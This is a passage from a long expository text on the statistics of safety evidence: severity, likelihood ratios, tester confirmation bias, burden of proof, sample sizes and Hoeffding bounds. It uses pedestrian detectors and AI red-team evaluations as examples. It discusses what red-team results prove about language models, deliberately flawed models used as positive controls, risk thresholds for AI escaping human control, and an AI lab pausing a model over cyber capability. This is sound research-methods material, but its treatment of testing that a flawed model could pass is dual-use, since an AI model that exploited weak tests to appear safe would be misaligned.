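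Another disagreement is over whether the test plan should affect the evidence. Suppose one tester planned to run 5,000 encounters and saw one miss, while another planned to continue until the first miss, which came at encounter 5,000. The likelihood ratio is the same for both, since the detector did the same thing. The severity is 0.96 for the fixed plan but 0.993 for the open-ended one, because a detector at the limit would almost certainly have missed one before encounter 5,000. Bayesians consider it absurd that intentions the tester never acted on should alter the evidence. Mayo replies that a procedure that makes good-looking results easy to obtain is a poor test, whatever result it produces.

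Neither severity nor the likelihood ratio is the probability that the detector is safe. If nearly every candidate detector were bad, many of those that passed a severe test could still be bad. Severity doesn't account for how common bad detectors are, while the Bayesian account includes this in the prior. Severity suits an inspector who must enforce a limit and doesn't want to argue about what a good detector looks like. The likelihood ratio is easier to use when several kinds of evidence have to be combined, because independent pieces of evidence, measured in bits, can be added together.

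### A clean result against one observed failure

The likelihood ratio makes it possible to check the view that only failures inform. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, does this for language models. In a red-team evaluation, testers send a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A prompt plays the part of a pedestrian encounter, and a harmful answer plays the part of a miss. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model, an elevated harm rate and half that rate, and asks how much evidence 520 prompts provide if none of them produces harm or if exactly one does. The formula for a clean result is the one derived above. For one harmful answer it becomes

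(p_u / p_s) · ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^(n − 1).

| Elevated harm rate | Clean result (bits) | One harmful answer (bits) | What the one harmful answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.8 | 2.8 | the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 1.9 | 0.9 | the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | the elevated rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.96 | the elevated rate |

A clean result always favours the lower rate, but how strongly depends on the elevated rate. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing none is strong evidence for the lower rate. If it is 1 in 10,000, even the worse model would probably give none, so a clean result is almost no evidence. A clean result and a single harmful answer carry equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about 1.3 in 1,000. This crossing rate is roughly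 ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), where n is the number of prompts and r is the lower rate divided by the elevated one (one half here), so it is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

Kaur's abstract describes a clean sheet as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which is easy to misread. When the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a single harmful answer is itself evidence for the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate predicts about five. The failure's 2.8 bits therefore favour the same hypothesis as the clean sheet's 3.8. Kaur states this later in the paper and gives the elevated rate below which a single failure counts against the model, about 2.7 in 1,000, or twice the crossing rate. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. At 2 in 1,000, the formulas give 0.75 bits for the clean result and 0.25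 for the failure.

Even so, the calculation refutes the general claim that we learn nothing from a passed test. It applies to statistical requirements and assumes that the prompts are independent, which they often aren't in real benchmarks. Popper's asymmetry still holds for a requirement that a model never produce a certain answer. Kaur likewise distinguishes whether a model can produce a harmful output at all from how often it does.

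Kaur extends the formula from single prompts to whole test procedures, such as a campaign in which an expert adapts each attempt to the last answer. The two rates become the chances that the campaign draws out harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. In an invented example, these are 0.9 and 0.1, and one failed campaign supplies 3.17 bits. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to supply as much. A high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together supply only 2.92 bits.

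These rates are hard to estimate. To measure how often a procedure catches a bad model, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them. The mutation test described earlier, in which engineers suppress reports of short pedestrians, would provide a positive control for a pedestrian detector.

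### Which tests people choose

The value of a pass depends on the tester choosing tests that a bad system would fail, and experiments suggest that people often don't. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software against a written specification. They tended to test only what the specification said the software should do. Greater expertise and more complete specifications reduced this tendency but did not remove it. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) describes a study in which testers talked aloud while they worked. The results suggested that the specification drives the hypotheses testers think of.

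An experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland measured the tendency more precisely. Forty-three first-year master's students designed tests for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. The researchers randomly assigned the students to two rooms, giving one group 30 minutes and several reminders of the time, and the other 60 minutes. They then sorted the tests into tests of behaviour stated in the specification ("consistent") and tests of something it did not mention ("inconsistent"), such as a lost connection to the music server. After they discarded invalid tests and one participant, 371 tests from 42 students remained.

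The full list of possible tests had 18 consistent and 50 inconsistent ones. Every student covered a larger share of the consistent tests than of the inconsistent ones, although the lecturers had specifically encouraged them to think of inconsistent tests. The effect was large by the usual conventions (r of about 0.6). Time pressure made no detectable difference, and the hurried group was slightly less biased.

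Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined this experiment with three replications, one internal and two at other sites. The preference for consistent tests persisted. Results differed between the sites, but in the joint analysis time pressure significantly increased the preference. Treating the null result from 42 students as proof that deadlines do no harm would therefore have been the same mistake as treating a short test run without failures as proof of safety.

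More than 80 percent of the Oulu students had less than six months of testing experience, and they designed tests without running them, so the experiment shows which tests beginners think of, not how many faults they miss. A consistent test can also still be a strong one. If the specification says that a telephone number field rejects letters, typing letters into it is a consistent test, and a badly written program would fail it. The bias does the most damage in cases the specification doesn't cover, which for a learned component are nearly all of them. A tester who starts from "report pedestrians at night" will probably try upright adults on a dark road before thinking of somebody kneeling to change a tyre.

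Using a language model to design the tests may not avoid confirmation bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary experimental evidence of this bias in tests designed by ChatGPT-4.0, now an old model, and proposes a group of cooperating models as a remedy.

### Leveson's charge against safety cases

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, extends the criticism from single tests to the whole safety case. She writes that there is always a way to argue that a system is safe, "whether it is or not". Because people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is, she concludes that regulators should not base certification on an argument for safety. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she restricts the term "safety case"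 to an argument for why a system is safe, the kind most open to this objection.

Her charge can be stated exactly in the terms used above. If a team can produce a favourable case for any system, the case is equally probable for a safe system and an unsafe one, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its severity is zero. Selective reporting can come close to this even when every measurement is honest. Suppose a team runs five campaigns of 1,000 encounters each and reports one clean campaign if it has one. A detector with p = 0.001 produces at least one clean campaign about 90 percent of the time, and one with p = 0.0005 does so 99 percent of the time. The reported campaign is then only 1.1 times more probable for the better detector. If the team had run a single campaign and reported it whatever the outcome, a clean result would have been 1.65 times more probable for the better detector.

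Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry. His speech *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes a lengthy safety case, prepared by an outside contractor in 2004 and 2005, that declared the aircraft safe and missed obvious risks. According to Leveson's slides, the inquiry held the use of safety cases primarily responsible for the accident. Haddon-Cave's own account is broader and includes reorganisation and funding cuts at the Ministry of Defence. He wanted to reform safety cases and rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety from the start.

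Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe what developers must do. *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), a message to a safety mailing list, argues that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer does not select what to show the regulator. This is right about selecting evidence after the work is done. But someone must still choose the required tests, and the experiments on testers found the bias in people who worked from a written list of what the software should do. Leveson's method of hazard analysis avoids part of this problem by starting from the accident and working back to the conditions that could cause it. Her slides report that it identified so many ways for a US missile defence system to launch by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. This result is impressive, but the account comes from the method's inventor.

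Defenders of safety cases concede a good deal to critics. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call confirmation bias a credible objection and acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits. They reject other objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson challenges a different part of Leveson's argument, objecting that she does not substantiate her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases (2025)* accepts the lesson of the Nimrod and asks authors to consider why the system may be unsafe as well as why it is safe.

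Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built the fullest reply into Assurance 2.0. Its search for defeaters and its countercase, both described earlier, require someone to argue that the system is unsafe. It also applies the idea behind the likelihood ratio, because it requires checking whether each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from a counterclaim. Driving five thousand kilometres of empty road would fit "the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000" and "the detector misses more than that" equally well, so it would add nothing to the case.

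This answers Leveson's objection in principle, because a case built this way can fail. Whether it answers the objection in practice depends on who looks for the doubts. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. His later experience at BlackBerry QNX suggests asking for doubts helps. However, a team that wants its system approved can write a weak countercase as easily as it can choose easy tests, so this approach works best when those who write the countercase have nothing to gain from approval.

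## Choosing the null hypothesis and placing the burden of proof

Test results often don't show whether a system meets its safety requirement. The decision then depends on the null hypothesis, because testers keep the null until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the null is that the system is safe, inconclusive results allow it on the road, and anyone who thinks it is dangerous has to find the failures. The same results keep it off the road if the null is that it is unsafe, and the manufacturer then has to pay for more tests. In legal terms, the side that loses when the evidence is too weak bears the burden of proof.

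### One set of results, two verdicts

Suppose the tester draws 1,000 independent encounters from the operational profile and the pedestrian detector reports everybody in time. For the "unsafe" null, the p-value is the probability that a detector right at the limit misses nobody:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

This is far too high to reject the null at the 5 percent level. The "safe" null is not rejected either, because only a surprisingly large number of misses could reject it, and there were none. One tester therefore accepts the detector and the other refuses it, although they agree about every encounter and every probability.

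The table gives the p-values for other results from 1,000 encounters.

| Misses | p-value, "unsafe" null | p-value, "safe" null | Verdict with the "unsafe" null | Verdict with the "safe" null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1 | refuse | accept |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 | refuse | accept |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.26 | refuse | accept |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.08 | refuse | accept |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.02 | refuse | refuse |

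With zero to three misses, the verdict depends entirely on which hypothesis is the default. Rejecting the "safe" null takes at least four misses, and a detector that is twice as bad as the requirement allows (p = 0.002) produces that many only about 14 percent of the time, so it goes on the road the other 86 percent of the time. Even a detector five times as bad as allowed passes about 27 percent of the time.

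The "unsafe" null has the opposite defect here. No result from 1,000 encounters can reject it, so the tester would refuse even a perfect detector. The tester could have calculated before starting that the test was too small.

More data reduce the influence of the default but do not remove it. With 5,000 encounters, the tester rejects the "unsafe" null after at most one miss and the "safe" null after ten or more. Between two and nine misses, the tester can reject neither, so the verdict depends on which null was the default. This disputed range is 0.4–1.8 misses per 1,000 encounters, down from 0–3 with the smaller sample.

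The choice of null also changes what a manufacturer gains from testing. Under the "safe" null, a manufacturer with a bad detector is most likely to pass if it tests as little as possible. In a campaign of 100 encounters, rejecting the null takes two misses, and the detector with p = 0.002 has less than a 2 percent chance of producing them. With no tests, it is certain to pass. Under the "unsafe" null, a manufacturer cannot pass without data, and one with a good detector improves its chances by collecting more. This is a good practical reason to place the burden on the manufacturer, which also controls the training data, the design and most of the test budget.

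### Producer's risk and consumer's risk

Engineers who inspect batches of manufactured goods call the probability of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the probability of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. A significance test keeps one of these risks below a chosen level, while the other depends on the sample size. With the "safe" null, a 5 percent significance level and 1,000 encounters, the producer's risk is about 2 percent for a detector exactly at the limit, and the consumer's risk is 86 percent for one that is twice as bad. With the "unsafe" null, the consumer's risk is zero and the producer's risk is 100 percent.

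Adelman's *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* quotes Jerzy Neyman's rule for choosing the null hypothesis from a 1950 textbook. The tester decides which error is more important to avoid, then chooses the null so that wrongly rejecting it is that error, which Neyman calls the error of the first kind. An engineer who fears accepting an unsafe system more than rejecting a safe one should therefore test the null hypothesis that the system is unsafe. Neyman adds that the relative importance of the errors is often a subjective matter outside the theory of statistics.

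According to Adelman, scientists nearly always start from a null of no effect, so a pesticide counts as harmless until somebody shows otherwise. Many people also take a failure to reject the null as proof that it is true. Adelman uses a borrowed analogy to compare this mistake to searching a messy garage quickly, not finding the pliers, and concluding that they are not there. The choice of null determines whom the mistake hurts. If the null is "safe", the mistake makes a weak test look like proof of safety, whereas if the null is "unsafe", it leads people to call a good detector dangerous, which costs the manufacturer money but does not expose pedestrians to an untested system.

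### Searching for failures when the burden is on the manufacturer

Koopman and Wagner call for falsification and also hold that a computer-based system counts as unsafe until shown otherwise. The two positions are compatible because falsification means testing a system by searching for failures, and the burden of proof determines what to conclude when the search finds none.

Suppose a team spends a week in a simulator looking for pedestrians that the detector misses, and finds none. If the default assumption is that the detector is safe, it is ready for release. If the default is that it is unsafe, the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and the team still has to show that its search would probably have exposed an inadequate detector, which a half-hearted search would not do.

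The choice of null hypothesis matters just as much when testing finds a failure, because it determines who must measure how often the conditions for that failure occur. A detector that misses people in rain capes, for example, breaks its requirement only if capes are common enough. If the null hypothesis is that the detector is safe, the tester who found the flaw must show that capes are that common, whereas if the null is that it is unsafe, the manufacturer must show that capes are rare enough or repair the detector.

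Rejecting the "unsafe" null is also a refutation, in the relaxed sense that Popper allowed for statements about probability. For example, one miss in 5,000 random encounters refutes the statement "this detector misses more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000". Confirming a safety claim statistically can therefore be the same activity as trying to refute its opposite, and the choice between the two nulls is about which statement should stand without positive support.

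### Precedents in weapons, medicine and chemicals

Defence procurement is familiar with the idea of presuming that a product fails until there is evidence that it works. In *Analyzing and Reporting Test Results* (1998), a panel of the US National Research Council discusses a missile whose accuracy the armed forces are testing. The null hypothesis may be that the missile falls short of the minimum performance that would justify buying it. The panel found that some testers used the term for the opposite assumption, that the weapon performs at or above the required level, a usage the panel called non-standard.

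The panel suggested a null hypothesis that the weapon falls short of a minimum acceptable level, set below the full requirement, and a test large enough that a weapon at the required level almost always passes. It did not want the strictest version, in which the null is that the weapon falls short of the full requirement. Such a test would probably reject many weapons worth buying. The lower threshold works for a missile because one that narrowly misses an ambitious requirement may still be much better than the old model. A safety limit leaves less room for this approach. If 1 miss in 1,000 is the worst performance that society will tolerate, the null cannot be set at a worse level, so the manufacturer must build a detector that is clearly better than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

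Medicine reached a similar solution while working on a different problem. In an ordinary drug trial, the null is that the new treatment makes no difference. This suits a company that claims an improvement, but a generic drug maker claims that its copy works like the original, and the easiest way to find no difference would be to run a small, careless trial. An equivalence test instead takes as its null that the two products differ by at least a stated margin, and the company has to supply data that rule this out. Adelman reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires such tests for generic drugs. A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version, with the null that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least the margin.

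A car manufacturer could use a non-inferiority test when it updates the detector's software. Suppose the margin is 5 extra misses in 10,000 encounters. The old and the new version each face 20,000 independent random encounters, and each misses 10. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Both miss rates are 0.0005, so the observed difference is zero.
2. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(2 × 0.0005 / 20,000), or about 0.00022.
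3. The 95 percent upper bound for the true difference is 1.645 × 0.00022, or about 0.00037.

The bound is below the margin of 0.0005, so the update passes. It would fail with a margin of 0.0002. If each version had faced only 100 encounters without a miss, a conventional comparison would have found no significant difference, and a hasty reader might have approved the update. But the update would have failed the non-inferiority test for lack of evidence. Passing shows only that the update is not much worse than its predecessor, so if the predecessor was unsafe, the update could pass and still be unsafe.

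There is no objective basis for choosing the margin. Adelman expects some environmentalists to object when an agency declares a small amount of toxicity negligible. He answers that the 5 percent significance level is just as arbitrary, but less obviously so. The same holds for the detector, where the public can understand and dispute a limit of 1 in 1,000, but few people would notice a change in the significance level.

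The argument for reversing the default on toxic chemicals goes back to a 1978 article by the environmental economist Talbot Page, which Adelman quotes. Page argued that accepting a harmful chemical as benign may lead to a catastrophe that far outweighs the chemical's modest benefits, while rejecting a benign chemical loses only those benefits. Conventional tests nevertheless guard mainly against the less harmful error, and they place the burden of proof on those who suspect harm. As Adelman prints it, the quotation calls wrongly accepting a chemical a type I error, but his next paragraph calls it a type II error.

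*A framework for unreasonable risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Page, 1981) describes two findings that American law on toxic substances then provided for. A finding that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk led to testing, and a finding that it "presents" one led to precautionary regulation. Regulators could therefore require somebody to produce evidence on the basis of a suspicion, before anyone had proved harm. Page did not conclude that regulators should wait for complete evidence, or that they should ban everything in its absence.

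False alarms can also be harmful. *Risk management and precaution* (Hrudey and Leiss, 2003) accepts that good risk management is precautionary by nature, but argues that the real problem is deciding how precautionary to be, which requires understanding both kinds of error. Its tools come from medical diagnosis, where a doctor has to ask how many of the people who test positive are really ill. Suppose that of 100 candidate detectors, 95 miss 1 pedestrian in 5,000 and 5 are just above the limit. If the rule is to accept a detector after at most one miss in 5,000 encounters, testers refuse about 25 of the good detectors and nearly all of the bad ones, so about five out of six refusals are mistakes. This may be acceptable, but nobody can judge that from the significance level alone.

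### Weighing the costs of the two errors

The National Research Council objects that significance tests "answer the wrong question". A decision maker wants to know whether a missile meets its requirement, which a p-value does not directly show. The panel found that analysts and decision makers often did not understand this. A pass or fail result also leaves out whether the system almost passed and how much uncertainty remains.

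The panel also criticized how testers chose error rates. Testers said that they ought to use significance levels of 5 or 10 percent but had to accept 20 percent because of their budgets. With the common choice of 80 percent power, such a test wrongly passes one in five of the systems that should fail and wrongly fails one in five of those that should pass. The panel rarely found anyone who had set these numbers by comparing the consequences of the two errors.

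Its preferred alternative treats the hypotheses symmetrically. The engineers set one level of performance below which the system is deficient and a higher level above which it is satisfactory, and they are indifferent about anything in between. They might call the detector deficient if its failure probability is at least 0.001 and satisfactory if it is at most 0.0002. The earlier rule, which accepts the detector after at most one miss in 5,000 encounters, then has a consumer's risk of 4 percent and a producer's risk of 26 percent. Allowing a second miss raises the consumer's risk to 12 percent and lowers the producer's risk to 8 percent. The choice between the rules depends on how serious each kind of error is.

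A small calculation makes the costs explicit. Suppose the manufacturer's detector is either good, with p = 0.0005, or bad, with p = 0.002, and that before the test the two are equally probable. Let C_A be the cost of a false acceptance and C_R the cost of a false rejection. The expected cost of a decision rule is then

½ · C_A · P(accept, if bad) + ½ · C_R · P(refuse, if good).

The table applies this to three rules for 1,000 encounters, with C_R set to 1.

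| Rule | P(accept, if bad) | P(refuse, if good) | Expected cost if C_A = 3 | Expected cost if C_A = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" null: accept up to 3 misses | 0.857 | 0.002 | 1.29 | 8.57 |
| Accept only if there are no misses | 0.135 | 0.394 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
| "Unsafe" null: refuse whatever happens | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If false acceptance is three times as serious as false rejection, the best rule is to accept the detector only if it misses nobody, which neither conventional test recommends. If false acceptance is 20 times as serious, the best rule is always to reject the detector, because even a test with no misses leaves an 18 percent probability that it is bad. Always rejecting becomes the better rule at a ratio of about 4.5. The rule that follows from the "safe" null performs badly in both columns. Accepting a detector after three misses would make sense only if false rejection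 were at least 14 times as serious as false acceptance.

The calculation answers the decision maker's question but, like any Bayesian method, requires a defensible prior. A significance test uses neither a prior nor the costs, although the choice of null and significance level only makes sense given some view of the costs.

The harms of approving a bad detector and refusing a good one may be less unequal than Page's argument assumes. In a driverless car, a detector that misses too many pedestrians replaces a human driver who might have seen them. In emergency braking that supports an attentive driver, refusing a good detector also leads to deaths, since some drivers will hit people whom the system would have saved. The case for the "unsafe" null is therefore stronger for the driverless car. However, refusal is seldom final. The manufacturer can usually run more tests and reapply, so wrongly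 refusing a good detector often delays the product rather than keeping it off the market.

### How rules assign the burden

Laws on dangerous products differ in when the burden of proof falls on the manufacturer. The philosopher Carl Cranor distinguishes premarket laws, such as those on drugs and pesticides in the United States, from postmarket laws, which typically require companies to learn much less about their products. He classifies California's Proposition 65, a law on exposure to toxic chemicals, as a mixture. It applies to products already on sale, but one of its rules on the burden of proof resembles those of premarket laws. A legislature can thus assign the burden separately for each question in a dispute.

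Vehicle regulation shows a similar contrast. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with federal safety standards, and the regulator does not approve a model before it goes on sale. It can test vehicles afterwards, but to order a recall it must show that the vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it.

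Type approval resembles the "unsafe" null because a vehicle cannot be sold until it is approved. Self-certification is closer to the "safe" null for the regulator, although the manufacturer still has a legal duty to comply and may not certify a vehicle it has reason to believe is noncompliant. The two systems differ mainly in who has to act when nobody has clear evidence. If an American regulator suspects that a detector misses children, it must build a case while the cars are on the road. A European authority with the same suspicion before approval can ask the manufacturer for more evidence and wait.

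However, placing the burden on the manufacturer does not determine how much evidence is enough, which is why lawyers distinguish the burden of proof from the standard of proof. Suppose an authority treats every detector as unsafe until it has stopped a car for a dummy in ten out of ten trials on a test track. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 100, ten times the limit, passes this test about 90 percent of the time, even if the track represents real roads perfectly. The manufacturer formally bears the burden, but the consumer's risk is as high as under a lenient version of the "safe" null.

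### The burden of proof for AI developers

Developers of large AI models face the same choice when evaluators search a model for dangerous abilities. If the evaluators find nothing, one possible conclusion is that the developer may release the model. Critics argue that this practice puts the burden of proof on a small team of outsiders, who have limited time to find any danger, and that developers should have to show their models are safe.

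*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set an acceptable threshold for each. Developers would have to present evidence that their activities keep each risk below its threshold. The illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for systems that escape human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it.

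The proposal cites nuclear power as one precedent. A reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that frequency without waiting for failures by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, much as Pai's fault tree combines component failures in an aircraft. No comparable breakdown exists for a language model that helps someone make a weapon. The proposal's illustrative thresholds also lack a unit, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be a very different requirement per year, per model or per user.

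One objection to reversing the burden is that it amounts to a ban. Nobody knows what a proof of safety for an advanced model would look like, so a rule that demands one would stop all development. Supporters reply that they are asking for strong evidence, which is different from a ban. Some sympathisers prefer a "burden of evidence", which a developer might meet by reporting how much effort went into a search that found no danger. Others worry that strict rules would hold back the most responsible developers and let less careful ones get ahead.

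The pedestrian example shows that this objection is partly right. A test of 1,000 encounters is too small for even a perfect detector to reject the "unsafe" null, so the rule is a ban for that tester, though not for a manufacturer that can afford a larger test. Whether a reversed burden bans advanced AI therefore depends on whether any obtainable evidence could show that a safe model meets the threshold. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such a case, and that few formal guarantees existed for the most advanced systems. If so, developers could not then have met a threshold of 1 in 100,000 by the proposed routes. This may be a reason to choose a different threshold or accept a temporary ban, but it is hard to see how it could justify presuming that the models are safe.

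Under the weaker version, if a developer can meet the burden of proof by reporting that a search found nothing, the null hypothesis is still effectively that the system is safe, unless someone also shows that the search would have found a danger that was there. A safety case is a natural place to make that argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but describes the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI systems as nascent.

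A recent decision at OpenAI shows how a reversed default can work in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to safeguards that depend on a model's capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not deploy it until the associated risks are sufficiently low. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

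On 7 August 2026, after preliminary tests of an unreleased model named Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" a critical level of capability. In statistical terms, the null hypothesis was that Astra had the dangerous capability, and the evidence was too weak to reject it. With the opposite null, OpenAI could have reported the same test results as no proof of a critical capability, and the framework would have required nothing further. Instead, the company tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new controls.

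An unresolved question thus led to precautions and more testing, as a "may present" finding did under the law on toxic substances. Work that met the stricter controls could continue, so the reversed default was not a ban on the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The burden of proof now applied to the decision to train, well before any decision to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

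OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, further evaluations had led the company to conclude that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for this finding before acting, it would have developed the model for more than three weeks without the additional safeguards. We cannot tell from one case how often such caution is unnecessary, and a company that reported every doubt as "cannot rule out" would soon have many false alarms.

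OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the burden. Under its framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, which would add independent evidence. In the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, a regulator would set the thresholds and the developer would have to convince that regulator, as a generic drug maker has to convince the FDA.

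## How many tests are needed: sample size and power

A manufacturer that bears the burden of proof wants to know in advance how many tests it will need to reject the "unsafe" null. The number depends mainly on the required limit. It also depends on how much better the system is than that limit, which nobody knows before testing and which the best-known formula leaves out.

### The smallest test that can succeed

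The quickest way to reject the "unsafe" null is a run without failures. A system exactly at the limit passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p0)^n. The tester wants this probability, which is the risk of false acceptance, to be no greater than a chosen level α:

(1 − p0)^n ≤ α, and therefore n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0).

When the limit p0 is small, ln(1 − p0) is very close to −p0. With α = 0.05, ln α is −2.996, so n is about 3/p0. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, after n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n.

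For the pedestrian detector, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 encounters without a miss.

| Required limit | Clean tests at 95 percent confidence | Clean tests at 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

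A limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many tests, but moving from 95 to 99 percent confidence requires only about 50 percent more. Lowering the confidence level therefore saves few tests relative to the confidence lost. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, reports that the car industry sometimes uses a confidence level of 50 percent for vehicle components. At that level, the detector would need only 693 clean encounters, but a detector exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

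The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester fixes their number beforehand. One miss in 2,995 encounters gives a p-value of about 0.20, and a tester who then continues until the result looks better raises the risk of false acceptance.

### The chance that a good system passes

A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000, half the rate the requirement allows, has a 0.9995^2995, or about 22 percent, chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. A detector ten times as good as required passes about 74 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of passing requires a miss rate of no more than about 1 in 13,400. The rule of three therefore gives the smallest number of encounters with which a detector could pass, but most detectors that comfortably meet the requirement would probably fail a test of that size.

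To give good detectors a better chance, the tester can allow up to c misses and increase n until it satisfies

Σ C(n, i) · p0^i · (1 − p0)^(n − i) ≤ α, for i from 0 to c.

The power is the same sum with the detector's true failure probability in place of p0. The table gives the smallest n for several values of c, and the chance that detectors of different quality pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters | Passes if twice as good | Passes if four times as good | Passes if ten times as good |
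|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 79% | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

The smallest plan that gives the detector with p = 0.0005 at least an 80 percent chance of passing allows 12 misses in about 19,440 encounters, or 19.4/p0. A plan that allows 11 misses gives it a chance of just over 79 percent. The 12-miss plan needs six and a half times as many encounters as the test that allows no misses, and the same multiple applies to any small limit. For a limit of 1 in a million, the manufacturer would need 19.4 million tests instead of 3 million.

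The table also shows that a manufacturer can improve its chances of passing by building a better detector. If engineers can make one ten times as good as required, it has a 92 percent chance of passing a test of 4,742 encounters. That may be cheaper than running nearly 20,000 encounters to prove that a mediocre detector is good enough.

### Exact bounds and Hoeffding's inequality

All these figures come from the exact binomial distribution. Some proposals for certifying AI systems use an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the observed average falls below the true one by at least t is no more than e^(−2nt²). In a run without failures the observed average is zero, so the tester sets t = p0 and solves for n:

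n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2 · p0²).

With p0 = 0.001 and α = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula requires about 1.5 million clean encounters, 500 times the 2,995 that the exact formula requires. The difference grows as the limit becomes stricter, because Hoeffding's formula divides by the square of p0. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for results that vary as much as coin flips, while the exact formula takes into account that the results of a detector that nearly always succeeds vary far less.

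Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certification procedure based on Hoeffding's inequality. A regulator first sets a maximum acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. The developer then tests the system without needing access to its inner workings. In their example, an emergency braking system, the procedure takes images in which the network has correctly recognised a pedestrian. It adds many random disturbances to each image, such as glare or sensor noise, and estimates the chance that a disturbance makes the network fail. It then averages these chances over all the images and uses the inequality to calculate an upper bound. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the regulator's maximum.

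Levy and Perl take their limit of 10^−9 from aviation and discuss certifying it at 99 percent confidence. They note that the developer can calculate the sample size beforehand, but they don't do so themselves. The formula gives ln(100) / (2 × 10^−18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 images. Checking a million images a second would take 73,000 years. At the same speed, the 4.6 billion clean tests that the exact formula requires would take 77 minutes, though somebody would still have to supply billions of representative images.

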